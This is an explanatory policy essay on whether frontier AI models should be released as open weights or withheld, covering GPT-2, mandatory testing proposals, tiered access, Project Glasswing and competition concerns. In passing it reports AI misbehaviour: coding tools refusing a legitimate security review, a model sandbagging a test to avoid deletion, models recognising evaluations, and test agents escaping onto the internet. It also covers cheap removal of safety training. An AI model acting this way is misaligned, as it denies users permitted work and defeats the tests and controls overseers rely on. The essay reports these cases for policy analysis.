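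By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had published larger models. When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also made an early estimate of marginal risk, reasoning that releasing the full model added little because readers had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public.

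The people who had called the fears exaggerated turned out to be largely right about GPT-2. The delay cannot easily explain why so little went wrong, since the detectors were unreliable and several groups already had copies. By 2024, anyone could train a similar model for about $20. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later joined Anthropic. Clark thought that well-informed forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that forecasters have "a poor record" on their timing, scale and severity.

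In 2025, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when its staff expected AI to advance in one sudden leap. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, rejected this account. He said that nobody had based the decision to release the model gradually on expecting a sudden leap, and that many security experts had thanked the company for it. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because OpenAI now seemed to want "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it would hold anything back. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems.

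GPT-2 was a false alarm, but withholding it did little harm because researchers were only waiting nine months for the full version of a model that wrote mediocre prose. A similar delay would do more harm if hospitals and businesses needed the model, and a mistaken release would do more harm if the model could break into their computers. The episode is therefore of little help in setting the threshold for withholding a model today.

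### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

By July 2026 the models in dispute were far more capable. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an open letter defending open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

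Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them. He also thought that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

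His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. Rules about publication would not help, because such a government could keep its best model secret. He proposed chip controls and action against distillation instead. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems and might pursue goals their developers did not intend. For this he proposed mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

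Amodei thought open models might be more dangerous, though he mentioned new training methods that might make them safer. He wanted regulators to rely on the tests rather than assume the answer. For the same reason, he objected to the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the opposite in biology, where someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders would need years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

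A month earlier, Anthropic had set out the powers it wanted governments to have. Under its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the rules would cover a developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Quartz (2026) lists the four dangers the rules would address: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and the use of AI to speed up AI development. Governments could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* adds that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

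In an essay published at the same time, Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and wanted an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to be able to block or reverse their release. The comparison works better for closed models, because the FAA can ground every aircraft of the same type after a crash, but no government can withdraw every copy of published weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats the steps a developer takes before publishing weights as especially important. A model that narrowly passes its tests might be acceptable as a monitored service but not as a download, even if the law requires the same tests for both.

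### How much access for how much evidence

A regulator that could only approve or forbid publication would often have to choose between two bad options. Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access in between, with developers allowed to release more openly only as they demonstrate greater safety.

| Level of access | What users receive | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model | A credible risk assessment rates the model as low-risk |
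| Verified access | Approved researchers can download the weights | The model exceeds a safety threshold but offers a clear scientific benefit, and the researchers can keep it secure |
| Sandbox | Researchers can experiment with the model but never receive the weights | The experiments are low-risk as long as the weights stay protected |
| No release | Outsiders receive nothing | Nobody has shown that any form of release would be safe |

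Özcan and colleagues expect most models to qualify for the first level. Verified access resembles UK Biobank, which lets approved scientists use volunteers' medical data on condition that they protect it. The sandbox suits researchers who want to study a model's behaviour but do not need their own copy. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never qualify for release, which would leave most of the world without them.

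They want government AI safety institutes to set the pass marks for these levels, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They also recommend that developers present a "safety case", a document that makes precise claims about a model, gives the evidence for each claim and explains why the evidence is sufficient. A developer might claim that its model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent, and support the claim with the results of trials in which amateurs tried.

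*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the tests. It comes from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The framework sorts models into three zones. Under the framework, a developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk is acceptable even after users remove its safeguards. The developer may offer a yellow-zone model in stages or to vetted users, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. It must suspend the release of a red-zone model.

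To find the right zone, the developer's staff have to attack the model. They fine-tune it on harmful material, edit its weights and try to draw out the most dangerous help it can give. Ordinary tests, in which staff type in harmful requests and count the refusals, show only how the model behaves while its safeguards work. Researchers have removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to last longer, but a user can still give the model that material later. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

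The developer must then estimate the marginal risk by comparing the model with existing ones. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology problems whose solutions might help someone make a weapon. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other open models scored about the same. A developer in that position can argue that publication adds little risk.

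The comparison can mislead, however. If the baseline is a closed model whose owner monitors users and blocks dangerous requests, attackers do not yet have its full capabilities, so an equally capable open model would give them something new. If the baseline is other open models, each developer can point to the last release and add only a little, as OpenAI did with the final version of GPT-2, but these small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues recognise this second problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

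Toh and Jain (2026) propose another scheme in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They would publish small models for education, require registration for many research models, and never publish the weights of the most advanced ones. An independent body would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and apply the strictest tier that any of these indicated. A model that could act for long periods without supervision might therefore go into the top tier even if its test scores were modest. The body could also place a model one tier higher until its developer demonstrated the required safety.

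This provisional placement is a practical way to put the burden of proof on developers. But no test result could lift the ban on publishing models in the top tier, so the ban departs from the principle of judging each model on the evidence. Toh and Jain define that tier partly by closeness to the most capable models at the time, so a model might leave it because newer ones have overtaken it, even though it is as dangerous as before. Amodei's position is more flexible because it allows that even a very capable open model could pass.

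### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had never intended to publish the model's weights, so the decision was about who could use it as a service. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

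The model had found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could have crashed any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The model found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers repaired both before Anthropic described them. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. Simon Willison, a programmer who does not work for the company, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

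The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Outsiders cannot check that total, because publishing the details before the flaws are repaired would help attackers. A separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides better evidence. The model reported 6,202 serious flaws in these projects. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, the search found almost 3,900 serious flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla also found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

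Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to maintainers, who had repaired 75. It was still early in the 90 days that the industry normally allows for repairs, and some repairs may have gone unannounced. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The head start is therefore worth less than the number of discoveries suggests, although a public release at that stage would have let attackers look for the same flaws before maintainers had repaired them.

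Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and said on 2 June that it still had not developed them. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to mythos.one, a personal website about these models, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a weaker model, while vetted users can apply for Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. No law specified what the safeguards had to achieve, so Anthropic decided when they were good enough. This is a weakness of voluntary withholding, because the developer who must show that the model is safe also judges the evidence.

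The US government soon disagreed with that judgement. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that officials identified a security weakness, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and export controls then forced Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. Whoever was right, officials could act on their concern after release because the models were closed.

### Who profits from the rule

David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He thinks the company uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams to comply. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, so a rule that keeps a rival from giving away a similar model protects Anthropic's income. When free use of Mythos Preview ran out, for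 example, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei pointed to the exemptions for companies with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. Under the June framework, a start-up that earned $50 million a year and spent $200 million on research would have no new duties.

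The exemptions address Sacks's objection as far as start-ups are concerned, but they would also let a start-up train a model above the 10²⁵ threshold and publish it untested, however dangerous it was, because the framework covers only developers that also meet the financial condition. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's later call to test all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Such a threshold would close this gap, but it would also bring some small companies under the rules.

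Large companies that want to publish weights have a better complaint. They would have to show that a model is safe after users remove its safeguards, while a closed competitor could pass with its filters and account checks in place. Published weights are riskier, which is a good reason for the stricter requirement. It still gives closed companies an advantage, and Anthropic would benefit even if its motives were pure.

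A company's interest in a rule is a reason not to let the company write the tests, though the rule may still be right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a proposal from OpenAI was specific about overriding other laws but much vaguer about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds and who would assess the models. The rules would depend on these details, and policymakers would have to work most of them out. If they leave that work to the leading developers, the charge of regulatory capture will be hard to dismiss. Public funding for the tests and independent assessors would weaken that charge.

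### Queues for approval

Sacks also objects to the delay. He calls Amodei's proposed agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait to renew their driving licences, and predicts long queues for model approval. He expects China to impose no such constraints and the United States to fall behind.

Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow food safety law, and most people support licences for drivers. He adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, such as labelling AI-generated content.

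These examples show that an industry can survive inspections, but not that inspectors could keep up with AI. A health inspector knows what to look for in a kitchen, while an AI tester may need weeks to fine-tune a new model and find out what it can do. By then, its developer may have a better version ready. Tse and colleagues would also have developers repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change a model's training, its tools or the way they release it. Narrow thresholds would limit testing to a few companies, but wouldn't shorten the wait for those companies or the users of their models.

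Legislators could give the agency a deadline, but it would achieve little if the developer had to keep waiting after it passed. If the developer could then release the model, the burden of proof would move back to the government, and an understaffed agency would approve dangerous models by default. Allowing release at the deadline might be acceptable for closed models, because the government can still order the company to withdraw them, but it would be much riskier for open weights.

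Other heads of AI companies have proposed different oversight bodies. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers one that the industry funds and the government supervises, like the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum under American leadership that certifies countries and companies. Hassabis's plan would probably cause fewer delays at first, but it would not stop a company that refused to take part.

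The objection about China is harder to answer. Anthropic concedes in its statement that testing would have to be global to work, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. Amodei hopes for limited cooperation against biological weapons, since these threaten China too. Without cooperation, American tests would still reduce the danger from American models, but foreign developers could publish models that would have failed those tests. Clark raised a separate concern about any new agency, that governments seldom give up powers. An unnecessary agency could therefore last for decades, while a false alarm about one model ends when the developer publishes it.

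### Dangers that tests miss

A model that passes its tests may still be dangerous, because testers cannot try every use and models can now often tell when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 per cent and 11 per cent.

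A model that recognises a test could behave well until its release. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that models' awareness of being tested makes evaluations less reliable as evidence and becomes harder to detect as models improve.

Supporters of withholding have a good reply for some of these tests. Testers checking whether a model can help someone make a virus can fine-tune it to cooperate, which makes it harder for the model to hide its abilities. They can also examine its internal workings if the developer gives them the weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend. These methods help less with alignment, because training a model to behave a certain way doesn't show how it would otherwise behave in situations that seem unmonitored.

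Another reply is that unreliable tests are a reason for more caution. This is correct when a missed danger would do far more harm than a delay, as the signal detection calculation showed. But if no test could ever be good enough, a rule to withhold models until they are shown to be safe would become a permanent ban, the super-strong form that most supporters of the rule reject. Those supporters therefore have to say in advance what evidence would satisfy them, and accept that some models that pass will turn out to be dangerous.

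Developers can reduce that risk by releasing a model in stages and watching how it is used. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from use works best when releases are frequent and the changes small, and he doubted that future models would differ so little from one another. Staged release also requires the developer to keep control of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three parts of oversight: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer that publishes weights mostly gives up monitoring and makes investigation harder, so it has to rely on the audit, which test awareness weakens. The objection therefore damages the idea that a test can justify publishing a very capable model more than it damages the case for keeping one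 under supervision.

### Defenders without access

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and added about 150 more in June, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. On that estimate, the programme had reached fewer than one in 500 of them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so attackers might get such a model while most defenders were still waiting for access.

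Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose work protects everyone else. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, the flaw no longer endangers hospitals that install the update. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Weaker public models can also find many flaws. In three weeks, customers used one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code.

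This reply holds for widely used software, where one repair protects millions of people. But it doesn't help a hospital that wrote its own booking system or connected its machines carelessly, because no software company will find those mistakes. Even with shared software, the hospital has to install the update, and many organisations are slow to do that.

Wider access would not have removed every obstacle. The volunteers who asked for fewer reports in May needed time and people to repair flaws, not help finding more. Anthropic has since said that it wants to shift its support towards repairs. Some of its partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes, so access could help more maintainers do the same.

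In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access for security professionals and includes its most capable models. Applicants still depend on a private company's decision, and foreign applicants also depend on the US government. Kahn describes a Financial Times report that British officials have begun to study what would happen if Britain lost access to American models, partly because the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June. The officials worried that even a short interruption could leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled attacks. Defenders who have downloaded an open model could keep using it during such an interruption.

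## The case for releasing models openly

Supporters of open release can also argue from precaution. They most fear a catastrophe in which a few companies or one government control a technology that everyone else depends on, and they see publishing weights as a precaution against it. If anyone can download a capable model, its developer can't switch it off for everybody, alter it secretly or decide alone who may use it. Supporters think this protection has to exist before anyone abuses such power, because a government that already dominated AI could forbid publication. Under the Rio wording, a lack of proof that concentrated power will do serious harm is not a reason to delay publishing the weights.

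### The letter of July 2026

Many companies made the case in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter of 24 July to which Amodei replied. The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, model developers such as Milstral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and two non-profits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter and thinks it was meant to discourage the government from banning or limiting open weights. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August Microsoft had counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

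The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition and give customers control over their own data. They also expect open weights to improve security, because defenders could use capable models and many researchers could look for faults. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal way to improve models, but accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern.

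The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories conclude only that prohibition is the wrong response.

Their demand for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" conflicts with precaution, because the Rio governments agreed not to wait for that kind of proof. It would also undermine their warning about power, since nobody has yet demonstrated that closed AI leads to tyranny. To be consistent in Steel's sense, they would have to apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers of open and closed AI. Supporters of the precautionary case for openness do this by accepting plausible evidence of either danger, so they must then compare the two.

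Many signatories would also profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become its main customers. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheap. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

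The companies' positions follow commercial interest less closely than they first seemed to. On the day of the letter, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the non-signatories that would gain most from a crackdown. Two of the three signed within days. Forlini suggests a different commercial motive for OpenAI, that it may not want officials to decide which models it can sell. If self-interest can explain both signing and refusing to sign, it is little help in judging who is right. Self-interest is still a good reason to check the companies' claims about their own products.

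### What outsiders can learn from weights

The computer scientist Andrew Ng argues in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and makes it safer. He also accuses some people who work on AI safety of stoking fear to obtain rules that suit them. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) suggests that an auditor with a model's weights might find, for example, that it repeats foreign propaganda or inserts backdoors (hidden ways for an intruder to get in) into the code it writes.

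An outsider who tests a closed model can usually only send requests and read the answers. The developer can change the model the next day or close the tester's account. With a downloaded copy, the tester can repeat an experiment as often as necessary, examine the model's internal calculations and let another laboratory check the result on exactly the same model. This independence is most valuable when the developer has a reason to hide a fault.

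Weights alone reveal much less about where a fault came from. Suppose a medical model recommends too high a dose of a drug. A researcher with the weights can measure how often this happens and study what the model computes when it does. But only someone with the training data can check whether the model learned the dose from a misprinted textbook, thousands of careless forum posts or planted text. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) therefore asks developers to also publish their training code and either the data or a detailed account of how they assembled it.

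The Open Source Initiative's example is Olmo, a language model from the non-profit institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and then used copies saved at different stages of training to observe how the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have done this with weights alone. Few of the best-known open models allow such work. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight models. His fully open examples, such as Olmo and Pythia, come from smaller organisations. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two categories because the company publishes much, but not all, of their data.

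The policy researcher Elizabeth Seger said in an interview with the Carnegie Council that many of the harms of open release require only the weights, while many of the benefits require much more. An attacker can fine-tune a model without knowing how anyone made it, but a safety researcher also needs the data, the code and a record of the developer's decisions. A company that publishes only weights therefore creates most of the danger but allows only some of the scrutiny. If it gives scrutiny as its reason for publishing, it should also publish the data, the code and the record of its decisions.

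A developer can also allow some scrutiny without publishing weights. Seger mentions research interfaces, fine-tuning on the developer's machines and rewards for people who report flaws. She thinks such rewards fall short of an open project, where outsiders can contribute repairs directly. All these arrangements require the developer's permission, which a developer with something to hide may refuse.

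### The comparison with open-source software

The letter begins with the programmers who started sharing their code in the 1980s, when many people thought software would improve only under tight company control. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the Open Source Initiative cites an estimate that this software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users. The signatories expect openness to make AI safer, just as public code made software more secure.

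Repairing public code is fairly simple. When someone finds a line in Linux that would let an intruder in, they can send a correction to the maintainers. Other programmers check it, the maintainers publish a new version, and everybody who installs it is protected.

Seger doubts that this will work as well for AI, because she expects a model's weaknesses to be just as easy to find but much harder to fix. A model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent, for example, depends on many weights that it also uses for ordinary chemistry, so the developer can't remove it by replacing a faulty line of code. The developer can train the model to refuse, but users can undo that training. Seger compares such repairs to the general problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, on which researchers have made only gradual progress despite spending millions.

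Not every user of an open model wants to install a repair, either. A hospital wants to replace faulty software because the fault endangers the hospital. Someone planning an attack would rather keep a model that helps with it, and the developer cannot patch that copy remotely. Releasing an improved version therefore protects honest users but does not stop an attacker from running the old one for as long as they have a machine that can run it.

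The comparison does hold for faults that hurt a model's own users. If an open model writes insecure code or performs badly in Swahili, anyone with the skill can fine-tune it and share a better version. By August 2025, Brooks reports, developers had shared more than 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Many people can adapt a model once they have it, but a hidden fault in Qwen could also pass into many thousands of other models, whose owners might never hear about it. Popular open models can therefore also be "single points of failure", the term the signatories use for a small number of closed models.

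### Suppliers who can refuse

A business that runs downloaded weights can keep working through a government order like the one that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. It can also keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws an old model that the business has spent months adapting.

Downloaded models also keep users' information private. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident who needs help planning a protest before morning. If she uses a closed model, her questions go to a company, and her government may be able to demand them. She may also lack the bank card the company requires. Gladstein, who works with activists at the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants these activists need, so many would need better equipment.

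Privacy is one of the best arguments for open weights, because a dissident could go to prison if their use of a model were disclosed. But a downloaded model gives criminals the same privacy, and nobody can design one that hides its users only from unjust governments.

Ng's team had a more ordinary reason to want a model that would not refuse. The team was checking OpenWorker, its own program for office tasks, for weaknesses. Ng writes in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) that when the team gave this job to coding tools running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one stopped early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. The team completed the review with two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. In July 2026, Hugging Face had used an open model for the same reason when it investigated a break-in.

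These refusals were false alarms. A program's owner and an attacker ask the same question about it, and an automatic filter cannot easily tell them apart. Closed developers can reduce the problem by verifying who their customers are, as Anthropic does for security professionals, but a small team with an urgent problem may not have time to apply for verification. Neither defenders nor attackers have to apply to use open models, so Ng's experience does not show which side gains more. Amodei disputes the signatories' view that defenders usually do.

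Open models also have a bottleneck, Hugging Face, where most developers go to find them. In September Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people use it to share more than 3 million models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a co-author of the July letter, promised to keep the website open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

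If Nvidia broke its promises, people would still have the models they had already downloaded, and other websites could host copies, so the bottleneck is less dangerous than a closed supplier. New developers would still face a setback because they need a place where users can find them. The open-weight movement also relies heavily on Huang. Gladstein writes that when Huang resigned in November, people in the industry feared Nvidia's support for open weights would fade. Nvidia soon reinstated him after input from "senior levels" of the US government, according to The New Indian Express' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after US government input* (2026).

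### Competition and concentrated power

Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor*. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave a similar warning in July. Begeek's *Pourquoi l’IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer du moment* (2026) summarises it as a fear that AI will become the playground of four or five giants. Two months after the warning, Delangue agreed to sell Hugging Face to one of the largest companies in the industry, which he thought would be a good home for it.

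*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) explains how power over AI can become concentrated without anyone intending harm. A company that controls access to the most advanced models may come to see its role as governing them as well as building them. Konwinski accepts that many leaders of these companies are thoughtful people, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". Later leaders may be less thoughtful, and customers without an alternative will have little influence over them.

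Open models limit this power by giving customers an alternative. If a closed developer doubled its prices, it would lose every customer for whom a free model was good enough. *Media Monitor* reports that closed models took the top eight places on one leading ranking in October, but that open models were only a few months behind. That gap makes little difference for most office work. Axios expects open models to make AI more of a commodity and reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. This threat to their profits is good evidence that open models restrain commercial power.

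The most capable open models are very large, so downloading one is much easier than running it. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, though many other open models run on a laptop. If each weight takes one byte, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load, as much as 175 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Storing the weights less precisely can halve that, but an ordinary household or small clinic still couldn't run the model.

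Such users can rent the model from a hosting company. They depend on a supplier again and give up some privacy, but they can switch to another host that offers exactly the same model. With a closed model, the developer decides which hosts may offer it, if any. Publishing the weights therefore lets more people run and adapt a model and creates competition among hosts, but the chips remain concentrated. Hedlin cites an estimate that 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States.

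Publishing weights does even less to spread the ability to train the next model. Brooks concedes that the most advanced models require immense money and computing power. If progress continues to depend on scale, he expects that only a few wealthy companies will be able to build them, and perhaps only those with other profitable businesses will give them away. These companies could stop publishing weights at any time, as Meta did when it kept the weights of Muse Spark private. Users would keep the old models but fall further behind. Much of the supply already comes from China, whose models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026).

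The precautionary case must also cover political power, because permanent tyranny might be as bad as an attack with a published model. Suppose a government has 10,000 times as many chips as its opponents. If both use the same open model, the government can run 10,000 copies for every copy its opponents run. If the only capable model is closed and the government controls it, the opponents have none. Open weights leave the opponents better off, since even one copy can help them organise or expose official lies, but they are still far from equal to the government, which might also have a better, unpublished model. Open weights therefore protect people well against high prices and arbitrary refusals, but much less well against a state that already controls the chips and the police.

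Chatham House goes too far in claiming that only decentralised access to AI can reduce the risk of concentrated power. Competition law can also reduce it, and governments can pay for computing power for researchers, as the signatories of the July letter request. Supporters of openness can answer that governments may be slow or side with the companies. Open weights are a useful safeguard in that case, because they don't depend on an official acting in time.

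### Who decides about release

People often say that open release "democratises" AI. In her Carnegie Council interview, Seger distinguishes four meanings of the word: more people can use AI, help develop it, share its profits, or take part in decisions about how society governs it. Publishing weights mainly helps more people develop AI, by letting them build on a model they could not afford to train. It also makes AI cheaper to use for people with suitable equipment or a good hosting provider. It spreads profits only to those who manage to build a business on the model.

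Publishing weights does nothing by itself for the fourth kind. Seger considers this kind the most important because most people will never have the skill or equipment to develop AI but will live with its effects. Konwinski complains that a leading laboratory assumed a decision about access was its own to make. A company that publishes dangerous weights makes the same assumption, and nobody can reverse its decision. The Wingspread participants would have objected to both, since they wanted the people affected to have a say. A public body that consulted widely might still choose openness, and its decision would have a better claim to be democratic.

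Brooks would let developers publish powerful models unless the risk was unacceptable and nobody could reduce it by less burdensome means. He objects to the growing habit of publishing only models that lag behind the best closed ones, because workers and small businesses would then have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies", which he calls digital feudalism. He also points out that a model's safeguards are only one layer of protection. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers, banks can block payments, and security firms can repair software, whichever model an attacker uses.

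If necessary, Brooks would require developers of the most advanced models to obtain outside tests, share the results with government institutes and write down their reasons for release. Supporters of withholding want most of this too. They disagree with him mainly about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks would let the developer publish the model, while they would have it wait.

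In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave attackers "only negligible advantages", but since Claude Mythos Preview that claim no longer holds for computer security. His argument against permanent restrictions does not depend on that claim. If the law always kept open models years behind closed ones, customers would have less and less power to leave, and a few companies would control the tools that everyone else needed.

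Seger would let a developer keep a model closed while people study its effects, then decide whether to publish it. She rejects the idea that a model must be always open or always closed. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, similarly reject the choice between a few dominant laboratories and powerful open models without adequate oversight. The risk of concentrated power is a strong argument against a general ban on open weights, but a weak one against briefly delaying the release of one dangerous model, as long as other capable models remain open.

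## The case for slowing or limiting development itself

Keeping a model's weights private protects the public only as long as the developer controls the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Their weights were private, so a rule against publishing weights would not have stopped them. Some people conclude that companies need limits on what they build as well as on what they release.

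Their worry has grown because AI systems now do much of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. Anthropic warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Tests before release would come too late to prevent this, because a company can use a model to build the next one before releasing either.

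Better alignment might not be enough either. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). An aligned system tries to do what people want, but people who cannot follow its reasoning cannot check whether it has succeeded, and may end up approving whatever it recommends. Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity fits this danger better than it fits most decisions about publishing model weights.

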